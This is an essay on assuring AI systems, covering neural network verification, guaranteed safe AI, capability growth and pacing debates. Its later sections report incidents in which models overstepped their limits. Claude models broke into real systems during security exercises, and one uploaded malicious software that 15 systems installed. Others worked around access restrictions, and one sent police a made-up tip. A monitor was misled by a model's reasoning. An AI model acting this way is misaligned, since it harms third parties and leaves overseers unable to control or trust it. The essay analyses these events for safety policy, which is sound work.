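The larger version of the first transformer, from 2017, had 213 million parameters, about 16,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The gap has narrowed since then if VGG16 counts as within reach, but it has grown about 800-fold if measured against the small transformers. The small transformers seem the more relevant comparison for AI assurance, because they share the basic design of language models. But even these transformers are unusually shallow and narrow, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them for the competition, wanted them to be easier to verify. They also classify only about 60% of their test images correctly.

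As with software, builders can make verification easier by giving up some capability. One group trained image classifiers so that tools could verify them. One of these networks classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photos correctly, while ordinary networks get more than 95% right. For 66% of the photos, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would stay right after any change of up to 2 in 255 to the pixel values. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of photos the verifier could prove this for fell to 60.3%, and it ran out of time more than twice as often.

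These verifiers are also less trustworthy than a proof assistant. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most treat arithmetic as exact, although real networks compute with rounded numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check.

The competition includes one attempt to specify something about language. A small network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The researchers collected different wordings of a question, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the network recognises every point in the box. But a new wording could fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't guarantee that points inside it correspond to questions with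 the same meaning.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Without information about how a network works, a verifier has to bound everything the network might do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to improve on this by first working out how the network computes its answers. They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

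Checking every input is impossible for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. But the tiny transformers had learned the simple method of attending most to the largest number and copying it. A proof that uses this fact can check how the model treats small combinations of numbers instead of every complete input.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, because a trained network implements its method only approximately. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of all the small deviations at once, and together these can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

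Recent work covers somewhat larger models, but only parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh how relevant words are to each other, in GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. In the second of the model's 12 layers, the paper's method certified 47.9% of 480 queries under very small changes to the input, compared with 0.2% for an older method. These certificates apply to a step inside the model, not to the text it produces.

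This approach could turn a search problem into a proof-writing problem, and AI has made much more progress on writing proofs. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, because a clever model can't reduce the number of states. Donaldson sees writing a proof as more like programming, which may be why language models do it well. An AI that could explain a network's methods and prove the explanation correct might avoid much of the search. Nobody has shown this for a whole language model, and a short, accurate explanation may not exist.

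### The case for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argued that tests can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems, because a system may behave differently in situations that nobody tried. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the yearly chance of an accident.

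One version puts a verified gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world. The AI can use any method to produce a plan, but the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if it meets the specification, so nobody has to understand the AI itself. Dalrymple told The Next Web (2024) that this would use frontier AI as an engine while keeping it on "rails of mathematical reasoning".

Electricity grids show where this could work. The neural network competition includes networks that propose how much power each generator should produce. Engineers can write down most of the important requirements: supply must match demand at each point, and no line, generator or voltage may exceed its limits. Even here, the changes in demand that the problem allows don't exactly match physical laws, as the people who set it note. A proof about such a neural network applies to the equations, so someone still has to measure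 how well they describe the grid.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that this difficulty is decisive for the threats people worry about most. A proof applies to symbols, and connecting it to the world requires an accurate model and measurements of the starting conditions. Biologists can't predict in detail what a new molecule will do in a human body, so nobody can prove that it is harmless. Dickson also expected physical inspections to remain necessary, because a proof that comes with a device doesn't show that the device matches the proof.

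Harm is hard to specify even when the science is simple. The same chemistry answer can help a student or a poisoner, and which one it helps depends on facts about the user that aren't in the text. A rule that blocks every such answer would be easy to state but would make the model much less useful.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues already define their guarantee relative to a world model, and Dalrymple told The Next Web that proofs rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about what an attacker can do. A cautious world model could also include everything that might happen instead of predicting what will happen, as verifiers do with their enclosing shapes. But the gatekeeper would then reject many safe plans.

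The history of verification supports the modest version of this proposal. Proof worked best on train controls and arithmetic circuits, where engineers could state the required behaviour and largely control the surroundings. Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple helped to start, has also moved in this direction. The first technical area in ARIA's revised plan is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce verified artifacts. Such agents could make the systems an AI might attack much more secure, without anyone having to specify harm in general.

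### What testing found, and when

AI companies mostly rely on behavioural testing. They give a model many tasks before release, look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and monitor some of its later use. Anthropic's reports from 2026 show that problems can stay hidden for a long time.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic by then called an older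 model.

The company then searched 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious as the four. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 4,000 person-years to review all 481 million, so AI already makes possible some kinds of assurance that would otherwise be impractical.

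The incidents took longer to understand than to find. In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were not. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

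Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a real one. A test environment is a model of the world, and it can omit important details, just as the processor models in software proofs can.

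The next disclosure came on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw, worked around access restrictions and submitted a form they should have left alone. In the last case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated July 18 and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had treated the message as spam. Anthropic considers the impact of all these cases minimal.

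The model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. IronFleet's specification had the same kind of gap, since it didn't forbid counting a request twice. There was no proof to mislead anyone in the model's case, but the people who wrote the rules had still left out one they wanted.

These cases come from one company that searched its records and published what it found, so they can't show how common such delays are. They probably understate the typical delay, because they can't include problems that nobody has found yet. On the other hand, the security exercises ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's products, and the company's tests suggest that those safeguards would have stopped most of the attacks.

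### How much further ahead is the next system?

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the systems change. If capability doubles every T months and assurance takes D months, then when the assurance is complete, the newest systems are 2^(D/T) times as capable as the one it covers.

METR provides the best-known estimate of T. It estimates how long software tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update put the doubling time at a little over four months for models since 2023. That update predates the strongest models of late 2026, so the current figure may differ. The table uses both values, rounded to whole months.

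| Delay | Example | T = 7 months | T = 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | False police tip | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 months | Break-in of January 2026 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 24 months | A hypothetical two-year evaluation | 11 | 64 |
| 48 months | Amazon's verified authorization engine | 120 | 4,100 |

By this measure, a delay of two months hardly matters, but a delay of four years makes the result useless for judging the newest systems. The two incidents give only minimum values for D, because discovering a problem is just the start of assurance. The formula also leaves out the assurance that carries over from an old model to its successor. Re-verifying seL4 after large changes took between a sixth and a third of the earlier proof effort, and Anthropic can rerun its new tests on every later model.

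Task length doesn't measure danger either. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard to check, and one new ability, such as recognising that it is being tested, could make checking much harder without changing the task length.

If T and D stay the same, the ratio between the newest systems and the last assured one stays constant. The ratio grows if AI speeds up development but not assurance. If AI makes both twice as fast, the ratio stays the same because D/T doesn't change.

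### Forecasts for effort, delay and reach

For software around AI models, the effort ratio should fall well below seL4's 5 if people can reuse specifications and let AI write the proofs. It will fall much less if each product needs its own specification, because people need time to review each one. For assuring the behaviour of general models, chip design is the better guide. Checking chips came to take a growing share of the work relative to designing them, even though companies had strong reasons to pay for checking. The same is likely in AI unless AI can do most of the checking and people have good grounds to trust the results.

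The delay in assuring new software components with clear specifications should be a matter of months. The Signal proofs took four weeks, and ARIA assumes a similar pace in its eight-week sprints. Software that runs on many processors at once could still take years, though nobody has yet published a serious attempt with the newest models. Assurance of model behaviour is likely to lag by several months with each new generation of models, because testers keep meeting situations they hadn't thought to test. Companies can cut the time they need to notice an incident to days by isolating their test systems and reviewing every transcript promptly, but they would still need as long to explain the incident or to find out whether a new model will do the same.

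AI is likely to do worst on reach. For the next few years, proofs about whole networks will probably remain limited to small or specially trained ones, while the largest models keep growing. A compact proof of a useful property for a complete language model, even one as old as GPT-2, would undermine this forecast. So would a competitive model designed to be verifiable, as Matra's train software was. Testing already reaches the largest models, but like fuzzing, it gives no guarantee about untested inputs.

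The forecast about software is the most reliable of these because it extends a record of similar systems. That record includes nothing like a general-purpose model, and no software that reasons about whether someone is testing it.

### Slow down, adapt, or check faster?

People who accept that assurance lags disagree about what to do. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

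The formula gives a rough estimate of what such a wait could achieve. Suppose capability doubles every four months, and companies make no progress for three months after each doubling. The doubling time T then rises from four months to seven, and a seven-month delay in assurance leaves the newest systems twice as capable as the assured one instead of 3.4 times. The real effect would be smaller, because companies could continue their other research during the wait. A 90-day wait would have been long enough to detect the false police tip but not the January break-in. The wait would help most if companies used it to search for problems they had missed.

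David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. But its incident reports also support the case for pacing, and publishing them was not good publicity for the company.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the slowness with which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI has effects. They call for institutional reform and for making society more resilient. If they are right, D should be compared with the time it takes to put a model to consequential use, as well as the time until the next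 model.

The history of software partly supports this argument, because useful techniques of all kinds took well over a decade to spread. But organisations were just as slow to adopt verification, so slow change helps assurance only if someone uses the extra time to work on it. Slow change also doesn't protect against what models do inside the companies that build them. Claude broke into other people's systems during testing, before any customer had to change how they worked.

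The remaining option is to use AI to speed up assurance. Donaldson quotes the principle behind this approach from the call that funds Keystone, which says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The competition for network verifiers provides a small example. A team at Stony Brook University built a tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. According to Ladner and colleagues, it came second, with 97% of the winner's score, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years.

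That principle holds when a reliable checker examines the AI's work, but not when the check depends on another AI model's judgment. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Faster assurance is therefore a good answer for software with a specification, but a much weaker one for behaviour that can only be assessed by judgment.

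A government could adopt all three positions, but different observations would favour each one. The case for pacing would strengthen if T kept falling while companies continued to discover serious behaviour months after it happened. It would weaken if testers searched hard during several mandatory waits and found nothing important they had missed before. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view would gain support if serious harm appeared only after organisations had widely adopted a model, and would lose support if harm kept occurring during development or within weeks of release.

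A team could test AI-assisted assurance by recording the effort of specifying, building and proving a new concurrent system with AI, and checking whether the ratio falls below 5. To test assurance of a model's behaviour, a company could publish its predictions of how the model will fail before releasing it. A year later, outsiders could compare those predictions with the failures people found.
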